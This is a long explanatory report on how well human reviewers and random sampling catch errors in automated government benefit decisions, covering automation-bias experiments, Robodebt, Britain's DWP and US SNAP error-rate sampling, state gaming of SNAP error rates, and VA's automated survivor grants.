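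Even a single case can show how a mistake happened. Many Robodebt debts shrank or disappeared when someone checked the payslips, which is good evidence that removing this check led to false debts. There is poor evidence that a fall in total staff numbers caused them, because compliance staffing was growing while the government was issuing the false debts.

The Dutch cases and the human-assisted findings in Michigan show that involving a person does not guarantee that errors will come to light. Reviewers may still have helped, since nobody knows how many more errors there would have been without them.

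To find out how often staff cuts lead to failure, researchers would need to compare error rates before and after the cuts at many agencies, including those that never made the news. Few agencies could supply the data. An agency that stops checking samples of its decisions when it cuts reviewers has no error rate to report, and researchers who relied on complaints or scandals instead could easily count it as a success.

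## Do human reviewers catch automated errors when they are kept?

In Michigan, employees played some part in about 10,000 unemployment fraud findings that the state later reversed. They had a chance to question each accusation before it went out. Many laws assume that a person in that position will notice a mistake.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that nobody has shown that people can reliably catch automated errors. He adds that rules that rely on them to do so can protect the agency better than the public.

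### Green's argument and the replies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that describe how people should oversee government algorithms. He found three approaches and thought each had a weakness:

- Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software. An official who approves every result without opening the file can satisfy such a rule.
- Others let officials override the software. But people often override it when it is right. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates.
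- The strictest demand "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system and weighs all the evidence. But automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check, and an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more.

Green's second objection is that the rule shifts blame onto caseworkers. Agency leaders choose the software and decide how staff will use it, but a caseworker's name is on the approval when a decision is wrong. The rule also makes faulty software seem safe to adopt. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of review works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm. If staff constantly have to override a tool, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

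Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result, so his evidence doesn't count against checking a quality sample afterwards. He also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines this case.

Later researchers have mostly accepted that oversight often fails, and have asked when it works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks for the answer in the system's design, the person overseeing it and that person's working conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree with Green that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They want agencies to appoint and train overseers, give them real control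 and judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. They also want other staff to watch for patterns across many decisions.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the law should require tests of human oversight, which is close to what Green wants. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether an ordinary benefits office can meet the conditions for good review. Experiments can help answer that question, but a framework can't settle it.

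### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles whose work includes helping people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across participants.

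The suggestions helped on average. Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right, while those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. To see what a wrong suggestion did, the researchers looked at 35 questions that at least some participants had seen with one. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
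| Easy | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

A wrong suggestion halved the caseworkers' accuracy. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered without help. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so that result is less certain than the overall one.

The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy was only 0.04.

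A real chatbot built for such caseworkers got 85% of the study's questions right. Suppose a chatbot with that accuracy suggests answers to 1,000 questions like the 35 in the table, so that 150 suggestions are wrong. At the rates in the table, caseworkers would fix 28 of those and replace about 230 correct suggestions with wrong answers. They would end up with 648 correct answers, far more than the 380 they would have managed alone but fewer than the 850 they would have got by copying all the chatbot's answers.

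Reviewers in a benefits office could do better than the caseworkers in this study. The caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could check suggestions only against memory. Their jobs also cover a dozen or more programmes, while officials who decide food stamp claims have more training in the rules and can open the file.

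### Disagreeing with the computer in the wrong cases

Several experiments found that people were often sceptical of computers' advice, but this did not make them much better at spotting bad advice. Training reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore do little to help them catch errors.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They gave some participants an AI that ignored gender and nationality. They gave others one that used both and favoured men and Germans, and warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

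The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely, and they were no more likely to follow the fair one than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers concluded that the professionals distrusted algorithms and showed no automation bias. The discriminatory AI still did harm, because people who used it became less likely to choose women and Italians.

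People may prefer advice that matches what they already think. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers who tried a mock crime prediction system followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Gaudeul and colleagues cite similar findings, including those of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who studied public sector decisions and called the pattern "selective adherence". Reviewers who follow advice this way will catch errors that contradict their intuition but miss errors that fit their prejudices.

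Training may make people less likely to follow wrong advice without making them less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%, but both groups more often rejected correct advice. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct, so they don't mean that the public caught 91% of the errors.

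Whether reviewers correct an error can also depend on whether it is harsh or lenient. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors*, showed education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some that a person had given the mark and others that an AI had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 Greek teachers took part. The teachers corrected lenient marks about equally often whether they thought a person or an AI had given them. But they were less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought it came from an AI, which widened the study's measure of unfair grading by 22%. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge harsh marks they thought came from an AI.

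A false debt notice is also a harsh error, so if caseworkers react as these teachers did, they will be slowest to correct the automated mistakes that hurt claimants. But marking an essay is very different from assessing a debt, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment in a benefits office.

Given these results, the number of overrides is a poor measure of careful review. Some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker who wants to look independent reverses 100 of the 1,000 at random. On average, she corrects five errors and makes 95 correct decisions wrong.

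### Why people miss rare errors

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) explains that people often miss things they seldom find, such as weapons in luggage or abnormalities in medical scans. Someone who has found nothing in the last hundred files expects nothing in the next one. She stops looking sooner and needs stronger evidence before calling something a mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) describes the same tendency in people who classify images of blood cells. When diseased cells are rare, these people answer "no" more often and miss a larger share of the diseased cells.

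Most of this research concerns images, so the effect could be larger or smaller when people read benefit files. Reviewers also need a reason to stay careful, and Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what it costs to provide one. As AI becomes more reliable, reviewers spend more of their effort on results that are already correct, and the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

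Suppose an agency's software decides 10,000 claims and gets 10% wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so they correct 800 decisions and miss 200. The agency then improves the software until only 1% of decisions are wrong, but the reviewers grow less attentive and catch only 40% of the errors. Now they correct 40 decisions and miss 60. Claimants are better off than before, but the reviewers find a twentieth as many errors in the same number of files. A manager looking for savings may well decide to cut the reviewers, which would raise the number of uncorrected errors from 60 to 100.

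Companies that employ people to label data often mix in items whose answers they already know, so they can score the workers and give them feedback. A benefits agency could likewise add old cases with known errors to its reviewers' work. Reviewers would see errors more often, and the agency would learn what share of the known errors they catch. The agency also needs this figure for the staff who check quality samples to estimate its error rate, because any errors they miss make the rate look too low.

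### Time, evidence, authority and practice

Unemployment officials in Colorado may have worked better without a backlog. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them to draft follow-up questions to claimants and employers for a set of old claims. The officials had help from a language model in some weeks and worked alone in others. Six members of the state's quality staff and senior management then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

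All eight officials said the tool was useful, and an agency that asked only them would probably have bought it. But the quality reviewers found no clear difference between drafts written with and without the tool, and it saved an insignificant four seconds per case.

The reviewers also compared the unaided drafts from the trial with the questions officials had sent when the claims were first processed. They preferred the trial drafts in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. Officials in the trial had no queue to clear, and the prototype presented the relevant information together. They also knew researchers would be looking at their work, and they may have been better than average, since managers had helped to choose them. The study can't separate these explanations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more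 on decision tools.

Extra time does little to help reviewers who have no new information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists either an AI's predictions or additional case information that the AI did not have. The additional information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. When a doctor and an AI read the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

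*Confirmation bias* (2026) re-examined earlier work in which simple methods of checking a language model's answers had seemed effective. Those checkers, too, had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A caseworker can keep a different advantage, because she can phone an employer for evidence that is not in the file. Dutch caseworkers who saw a risk score without the reasons behind it had much less information to work with.

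A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to act on it. Robodebt officers complained that they had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. Even without such an order, staff may hold back. In interviews after the European experiment, participants saw themselves as representatives of their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, though only 13 were interviewed.

*Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information. This accountability helps an agency only if reviewers have to answer for whether the decision was right. An officer judged on how many files she closes has a reason to agree with the system quickly. If she can't change the result, holding her accountable leads to the misplaced blame that Green describes.

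Loss of practice is harder to measure. Green cites research going back to 1983 which found that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. An officer who once worked out fifty debts a month from payslips would spot an odd total at a glance. After five years of approving totals on a screen, she might not, and her newest colleague may never have calculated one. None of the experiments above followed benefits staff long enough to show how quickly this happens.

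The Colorado trial suggests why an agency might not notice its staff coming to depend on a tool. Two officials said the tool often helped them find new topics to ask about. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared with the tool. Their managers would see better work straight away, but would learn only when the tool failed whether the two officials had been learning to ask better questions themselves or coming to depend on it.

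Experience with a tool doesn't necessarily teach people when to distrust it. In the experiment that The Parliament Magazine describes, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The European professionals complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been correct. A caseworker who approves a false debt likewise won't find out she was wrong unless someone tells her about the appeal.

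### Answer first, blind review or a later sample

Most agencies that keep reviewers show them the software's answer first, because checking an answer takes less work than producing one. Seeing the answer first also exposes reviewers to the influence that halved the Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy.

In blind review, the reviewer decides the case before seeing what the software decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments that found this reduces over-reliance on AI. In the Los Angeles study, the control group never saw a suggestion, so its members were in the same position as blind reviewers. They answered the 35 questions correctly about twice as often as caseworkers who had seen a wrong suggestion, so blind review could have doubled the share of chatbot errors for which a person gave the agency the right answer.

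But the control group was wrong 62% of the time, so as blind reviewers they would also have disputed most of the chatbot's correct answers. Blind review works best with people who usually get the answer right. Suppose an officer gets 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, the software gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 cases, which a second officer can examine, and miss only the five errors they both make. If both misread the law in the same way, those errors would also stay hidden, as they would in a quality sample.

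The agency also has to save the officer's first answer and send disagreements to someone else. Otherwise she can look at the software's answer, assume she made a mistake and change hers to match. Blind review takes about as long as deciding the case without software, so an agency that bought the software to save time is unlikely to review every decision this way.

Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards costs much less and picks up errors that earlier reviewers missed, but it comes too late to protect the people whose cases are in the sample. In American unemployment insurance, federal and state quality teams check a random selection of eligibility decisions every quarter. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) includes later audits among the practices needed to oversee AI agents, along with watching the agents as they work and steering them.

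Staff who check a sample can still be swayed by the decision they are checking. The Colorado trial avoided part of this problem by hiding where each draft came from. An agency could also hide the original decision until the reviewer has reached her own. None of these studies compared all three arrangements on the same benefit cases, so there is no good estimate of how many errors each would catch at the same cost.

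### What a reviewer can add

An officer who opened the shop worker's Robodebt file and saw only the annual total, the fortnightly average and the debt would find the arithmetic correct. She could study those figures for an hour, or ask colleagues to check them, and still not find the error.

In an earlier version of the radiology study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that unless people learn to combine their own information with the AI's, it is usually better to give a case entirely to a person or entirely to the AI. An agency that keeps a reviewer alongside its software therefore needs to give her something the software lacks. For her approval to be evidence that the shop worker's debt is right, the officer needs the 13 payslips and enough time to ask for them. She must also know that the law counts income fortnight by fortnight, and have the authority to cancel the debt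 and a place to record why.

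## How many decisions must be re-checked to detect an error?

An officer with the payslips can check whether one debt decision is right. An agency that issues 20,000 decisions a week cannot check every one this way, so it has to re-check a sample. A few hundred checks are usually enough to show that something is wrong, but measuring how many decisions are wrong takes far more. Even a large sample can miss a fault that affects only a small group.

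### The chance of finding nothing

Suppose 1% of an agency's decisions are wrong. If an officer re-checks one at random, the chance that it is correct is 0.99. The chance that two random decisions are both correct is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and each further check multiplies the result by 0.99 again. In general, if a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is:

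(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are wrong, an agency that re-checks 100 of them has about a 37% chance of finding no errors, so it would learn little from finding none. Re-checking 299 decisions lowers that chance to just below 5%, which gives the agency a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For any other error rate p, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

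The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error in front of them. If they notice only 60%, as they might when errors are rare, p shrinks to 0.6 × p and the agency needs more checks:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Checks needed if reviewers notice every error | Checks needed if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

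The formula does not include the size of the caseload, so a random sample of 299 works as well for two million decisions as for 20,000. The agency needs fewer checks only when the sample is a large share of the caseload. If ten out of 1,000 decisions are wrong, for example, it needs about 260 checks.

These numbers make it harder to excuse Robodebt's managers. Even if only one debt in five was wrong, they would have had a 95% chance of finding a wrong one by checking 14 randomly chosen debts against payslips.

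### What a clean sample proves

If a sample contains no errors, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit for the error rate at three divided by the number of checks. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, Cook (2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can estimate that fewer than 15% of pages contain one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

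If an agency re-checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, it can estimate that its error rate is below 1%. If it makes 20,000 decisions a week, almost 200 of them could still be wrong.

The upper limit is pessimistic and can mislead a manager who uses it as the best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution may backfire, and recommend combining the sample with what people already know. Suppose an agency tests new software on 30 cases and finds no errors, which gives an upper limit of 10%. If its staff get 5% of cases wrong, comparing the two figures would lead the agency to reject software that may well be more accurate. Prior knowledge can also justify more suspicion, for example when the 30 error-free cases come just after a complicated change in the rules.

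### Measuring the error rate

Finding one error does not tell an agency whether 1% or 8% of its decisions are wrong. To estimate an error rate near p to within a margin d, it needs about this many checks:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that about 95 samples in 100 would give an estimate within the margin. For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the agency needs 1,825 checks. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, about 7,300. With only 299 checks, the margin would be about 2.5 points, so the agency could only place the rate between about 2.5% and 7.5%.

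A larger sample doesn't correct for errors that reviewers miss. If 5% of decisions are wrong and reviewers notice 60% of the errors, the estimated error rate will be about 3%, whether they check 2,000 decisions or 20,000. An agency that has tested its reviewers on cases with known errors can correct for this by dividing 3% by 0.6, provided the reviewers don't also mark correct decisions as wrong.

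### Why small groups disappear

In a benefit office where 2% of claimants are self-employed and 1% of the decisions about them are wrong, a random sample of 299 cases from the whole caseload would include about six self-employed claimants, and most likely none of those six decisions would be wrong. To include 299 self-employed claimants on average, the office would have to check 14,950 randomly chosen cases.

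A more serious fault would be easier to detect, but a manager could still misread it. If half of the decisions about self-employed people were wrong and all the others were right, the office's overall error rate would be 1%. A sample of 299 decisions would contain about three errors on average, and a manager might well consider 1% acceptable without realising that the error rate for self-employed people was 50%.

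The remedy is to sample by group, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The office draws 299 cases from the self-employed and another 299 from everyone else, 598 in all. Suppose reviewers find 30 errors among the self-employed, about 10%, and three among the rest, about 1%. Adding the two samples together would give an error rate of 5.5%, which is far too high because the office deliberately checked so many self-employed people. It has to weight each result by the group's share of the caseload:

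(0.02 × 10%) + (0.98 × 1%) = about 1.2%

Sampling by group requires more checks as the number of groups grows: checking 299 cases in each of 20 groups means 5,980 checks. The agency must also know which groups to look at and record who belongs to them. In the city whose software doubled some tenants' incomes, the error affected people whose employers had sent a corrected payroll report, a group few managers would have thought to list beforehand. An agency therefore still needs to check some cases chosen at random from the whole caseload.

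### How many wrong decisions go out first

Suppose an agency issues 20,000 decisions a week and a new fault makes 1% of them wrong, or 200 a week. Its reviewers check five random decisions a week and recognise every error in them. The chance that a week's five checks include a wrong decision is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. On average, reviewers therefore find the first error after about 20 weeks (1 ÷ 0.049), by which time the agency has issued about 4,100 wrong decisions.

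The average hides a good deal of luck, so the table also shows how long the agency must wait for a 95% chance of having found an error:

| Random checks a week | Average time to first find | Wrong decisions by then | Time for a 95% chance of a find | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 weeks | 4,100 | 60 weeks | 12,000 |
| 20 | 5.5 weeks | 1,100 | 15 weeks | 3,000 |
| 50 | 2.5 weeks | 500 | 6 weeks | 1,200 |

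Increasing checks from five a week to fifty spares about 3,600 people a wrong decision, but increasing them from fifty to 300 spares only about 300 more, because the agency already finds the fault quickly at fifty. At that point it may gain more by checking sooner, since about 800 more people receive a wrong decision if reviewers examine decisions a month after they go out.

### From one error to a systematic fault

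A single wrong decision does not show that the software is at fault, because any large caseload contains slips such as mistyped dates. The total number of errors is also a poor guide to whether there is a new fault. If slips normally make 3% of decisions wrong, 300 checks will find nine errors on average. A new fault that makes another 1% wrong raises the average to twelve, but even without it, 300 checks would find twelve or more errors almost one time in five.

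The cause of an error is more informative. A reviewer who finds a doubled income in the invented city can pull ten other files in which an employer sent a corrected report. If the first error was isolated and only 1% of such files are wrong, the chance of finding two or more errors among the ten is about 0.4%. Finding two more doubled incomes would therefore be strong evidence of a common cause, and finding ten would leave hardly any doubt.

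Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) left out this second step for years. It underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021). DWP owed those it expected to trace an average of about £8,900 each. Caseworkers had failed to set or act on computer reminders to review a pension, for example when a spouse retired or the pensioner turned 80. DWP confirmed the problem in August 2020, after pensioners, a former pensions minister and a journalist had drawn attention to it. The earliest underpayment found dated from 1985, so the detection delay was about 35 years.

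DWP was already sampling its payments, but the National Audit Office explains that the money involved in any one year was too small for the samples to reveal a significant problem. However, about 94,000 of those affected were still alive, out of some 12.4 million pensioners, so a random sample of 1,496 pensioners, DWP's current sample size, would have included about eleven of them.

Reviewers might have missed some of the eleven, because only a small group of specialists fully understood the rules. The rest would have fallen into three types of error and could easily have looked like unrelated mistakes. DWP did not assess whether the errors it detected had a systemic cause, and the auditors recommended that it do so routinely.

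### Britain's annual benefit sample

DWP publishes a yearly estimate of how much benefit it pays wrongly. For the 2025–26 figures, specially trained staff reviewed 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of all claims for the six benefits covered, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The staff first compare the department's records, then usually interview the claimant by phone and ask for evidence.

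The department estimates that it overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending and underpaid 0.4%. Those percentages measure money, and the share of claims paid wrongly is often much higher, as DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) shows:

| Benefit | Claims reviewed | Claims paid wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Pension Credit | 1,991 | 37 in 100 |
| Universal Credit | 3,998 | 24 in 100 |
| Housing Benefit | 2,976 | 18 in 100 |
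| Disability Living Allowance | 1,198 | 9 in 100 |
| State Pension | 1,496 | 7 in 100 |
| Personal Independence Payment | 1,384 | 4 in 100 |

These figures include fraud and claimants' mistakes as well as the department's own mistakes, which are harder to measure because they make up a small part of the total. In Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, DWP estimates that official error caused £610 million of overpayments. Even with almost 4,000 reviews, the 95% range for that estimate is £460 million to £790 million.

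The sample covers only people who are receiving money, so it leaves out anyone DWP wrongly refused. DWP tested how much this might affect its estimate of underpayments for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The estimate is £8.4 million too low if refusals are wrong as often as payments, and £304.8 million too low if every refused claimant would win an appeal as often as those who appeal now. DWP regards the higher figure as an extreme worst case and does not adjust its estimate. People who appeal are not typical of everyone refused, so the true figure probably lies between the two. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen refusals would narrow this very wide range.

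How DWP treats people who do not reply can also distort the result. If a claimant does not engage with the review or send evidence, DWP stops the claim and assumes fraud. Until recently, Universal Credit claimants who later returned to the benefit stayed in the fraud figures because nobody checked the missing evidence. DWP now checks it and removes the assumed fraud if the evidence supports the claim. This change alone cut the estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024–25 by £130 million.

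An annual estimate is also too slow to catch a new fault. The latest reviews ended in October 2025 and the results came out in May 2026. If DWP had introduced faulty software in December 2025, the errors it caused would not have appeared in the statistics until May 2027. The sample is too small for regional figures, and a group that makes up 2% of pensioners would contribute only about 30 cases.

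Even a good estimate does not ensure that anyone fixes the errors. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gave the accounts a qualified opinion because of fraud and error, which means the auditors could not fully approve them. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports 37 years of such qualifications.

### Food assistance in the United States

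The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. States decide which households qualify and how much those households receive, and each state must re-check a random sample of its cases every month.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires a large state to review at least 2,400 paid cases a year. The state can reduce this to 1,020 if it agrees not to dispute the result because of its sample size. The smallest states must review 300, almost exactly the number needed to find a fault that affects 1% of cases. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) page *SNAP Quality Control*, the states together review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA reviews about half of those again. USDA combines both sets of results to calculate each state's payment error rate.

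USDA (2026) announced a national error rate of 10.62% for the year to September 2025. Overpayments made up 9.28% of benefits and underpayments 1.33%, and USDA adds the two together so that they cannot cancel out. Small errors do not count. The result came out in June 2026, almost 21 months after the first payments it covered, although state reviewers would have seen individual mistakes much sooner.

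A small difference in this rate can now cost a state millions of dollars. From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of their residents' SNAP benefits, which the federal government has always paid in full. Nebraska's rate for 2025 was 5.90%. If its 2026 rate reaches 6%, the state could owe about $20 million, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026).

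These samples are too small to settle a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. If the payment error rate were a simple share of cases, a true rate of 6% would have a margin of about one percentage point with 2,400 checks and 1.5 points with 1,020. The real calculation weights errors by dollars, so these margins are approximate, but Nebraska's measured rate could cross the threshold in either direction without the state making more or fewer mistakes. The state agencies' association, APHSA (2026), which has an interest in the matter, also warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly.

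### How states made errors disappear

When a state's money depends on its error rate, changing the measurement can be cheaper than improving the decisions. The USDA Office of Inspector General found in 2015 that states had changed the measurement on a large scale. At the time, USDA paid bonuses to states with low or improving error rates and could penalise states with high ones.

In all eight states the auditors visited, private consultants or special committees had helped to reduce or remove errors that the state's own reviewers had found. The consultants trained reviewers to keep looking for a way to call a case correct. Reviewers searched for expenses the household had never reported, or requested extra payslips, hoping that averaging over a longer period would bring the income closer to the original figure. In one case this reduced the error from $91 to $74.

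Rechecking only the cases that reviewers marked as wrong lowers the measured error rate, however large the sample is. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases and mark 60 as wrong, an error rate of 6%. They then recheck those 60 and change 20 to correct, so the rate falls to 4%. If they had rechecked the other 940 just as carefully, they might have found 20 errors they had missed, and the rate would have stayed at 6%.

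In seven of the eight states, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before the state hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The federal agency that runs SNAP objected that the audit had not considered other reasons for the improvement. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. Four of the seven states received bonuses totaling more than $15 million.

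Federal re-checking should have caught this, but in ten years the agency had fully reviewed the checking process in only three of the eight states. An expert panel had warned in 1987 that state employees had a conflict of interest when they measured their own state's mistakes. The auditors recommended that USDA consider having federal staff or an independent contractor do all the reviews, but states still do the first review.

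USDA then examined all 53 state agencies and found problems with the data in 42, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. It could not calculate a national rate for 2015. The Department of Justice later announced that Virginia would pay $7.1 million to settle claims over its checks, and Wisconsin agreed to pay almost $7 million. The last national rate before the gap was 3.66%, for 2014, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*. The 2025 rate is almost three times as high, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from worse decisions rather than more honest counting.

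The new penalties could also encourage states to refuse eligible households, because wrongful refusals do not count towards the payment error rate. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $200 a month each. A hundred of them have irregular wages and should receive only $60, so the state overpays $14,000 out of $200,000, or 7%. If it refuses fifty of those hundred, its error rate drops to 3.7%, even though fifty households have lost food assistance they were entitled to. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who want Congress to delay the penalties, write that some states have already tried to reduce errors partly by making benefits harder to get.

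Unlike DWP, SNAP has a separate sample for decisions to refuse, suspend or end benefits. Large states must review at least 680 or 800 of these decisions a year. In 2023, reviewers found a fault in 44.5% of them nationally, according to USDA. This figure also includes late or unclear letters and procedural mistakes, so it is not the share of people wrongly refused.

States face no comparable penalty for this second rate, and a state can do well on one rate and badly on the other. In 2024, Iowa's rate for refusals and terminations was 45.70% and Massachusetts's was 21.08%, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. But based on 2025 payment error rates, Iowa would owe nothing and Massachusetts would owe about $350 million.

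## What casework are AI agents taking over, and who checks them?

As of late 2026, there is little sign that agencies let AI agents handle whole cases. Most agencies use AI for a single step, such as finding evidence. The best-documented system that decides cases without a person follows fixed rules.

### What works and what is only planned

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability compensation to former members of the armed forces. It reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 367 in December 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only 28 of the 367 were for benefits processing, and most of those were not yet in operation, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

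VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary for the employee who decides the claim. It can check, for example, whether a navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of an area where the law presumes that service caused certain illnesses. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reports that the tool now works for more than 170 diagnostic codes. VA also uses AI to fill in memos about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, according to U.S. Medicine.

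The Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, has automated some claims from start to finish. Its software has processed more than 340,000 claims for Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled people, according to GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*. This count doesn't measure errors. In Kansas, the labor department's new system decides some unemployment claims automatically and leaves those that need judgement to staff, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

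Brazil and Britain use AI more narrowly. The examples in the table come from *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which found that most such tools handle one step of a process.

| System | Stage | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA benefits for survivors | Working since 2020 | Reads documents, grants claims and writes letters under fixed rules | Software grants some claims, staff decide the rest |
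| VA Automated Decision Support | Working | Finds and summarises evidence | An employee |
| US Medicare claims | Working, expanding to some pensions | Takes claims from application to decision | Software |
| Kansas unemployment claims | Working | Decides some claims | Software or an employee |
| Brazilian disability benefit | Working | Looks for fake medical certificates written by AI | The tool covers only this step |
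| British planning consultations | Working | Sorts the opinions in large numbers of public comments | The tool covers only this step |
| VA medical questionnaires | Pilot | Fills in forms from medical records | An employee |
| VA Smart Ratings Recommendation | Paused indefinitely | Would propose a disability rating | An employee would approve it |
| VA generative AI | Planned | Would sort documents and make a preliminary decision | VA has promised that employees will decide disability claims |

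It can even be unclear what stage a tool has reached. A congressman said in April 2026 that VA had been piloting the questionnaire tool since August 2025, but VA's website listed a similar one as not yet deployed.

### Grants that nobody reads

VA's system for survivors pays a monthly benefit to relatives of veterans who died because of their service. The software reads the death certificate and the application. If the claim meets every rule, the software grants the benefit, authorises the payment and sends the letter. It cannot refuse anyone, because every claim it cannot grant goes to an employee.

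The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample of 160 of the about 8,100 grants from the year to August 2024 and found that the evidence supported most of them. At least 190 of the 8,100 led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million, but at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and most letters left out findings in the survivor's favour, which VA would normally have to honour in later reviews of the claim.

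A VA analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, a month before the rollout began. The office in charge decided that the documents met the legal requirement and closed the report the same month. Its staff accepted the inspector general's finding in March 2025, almost five years later.

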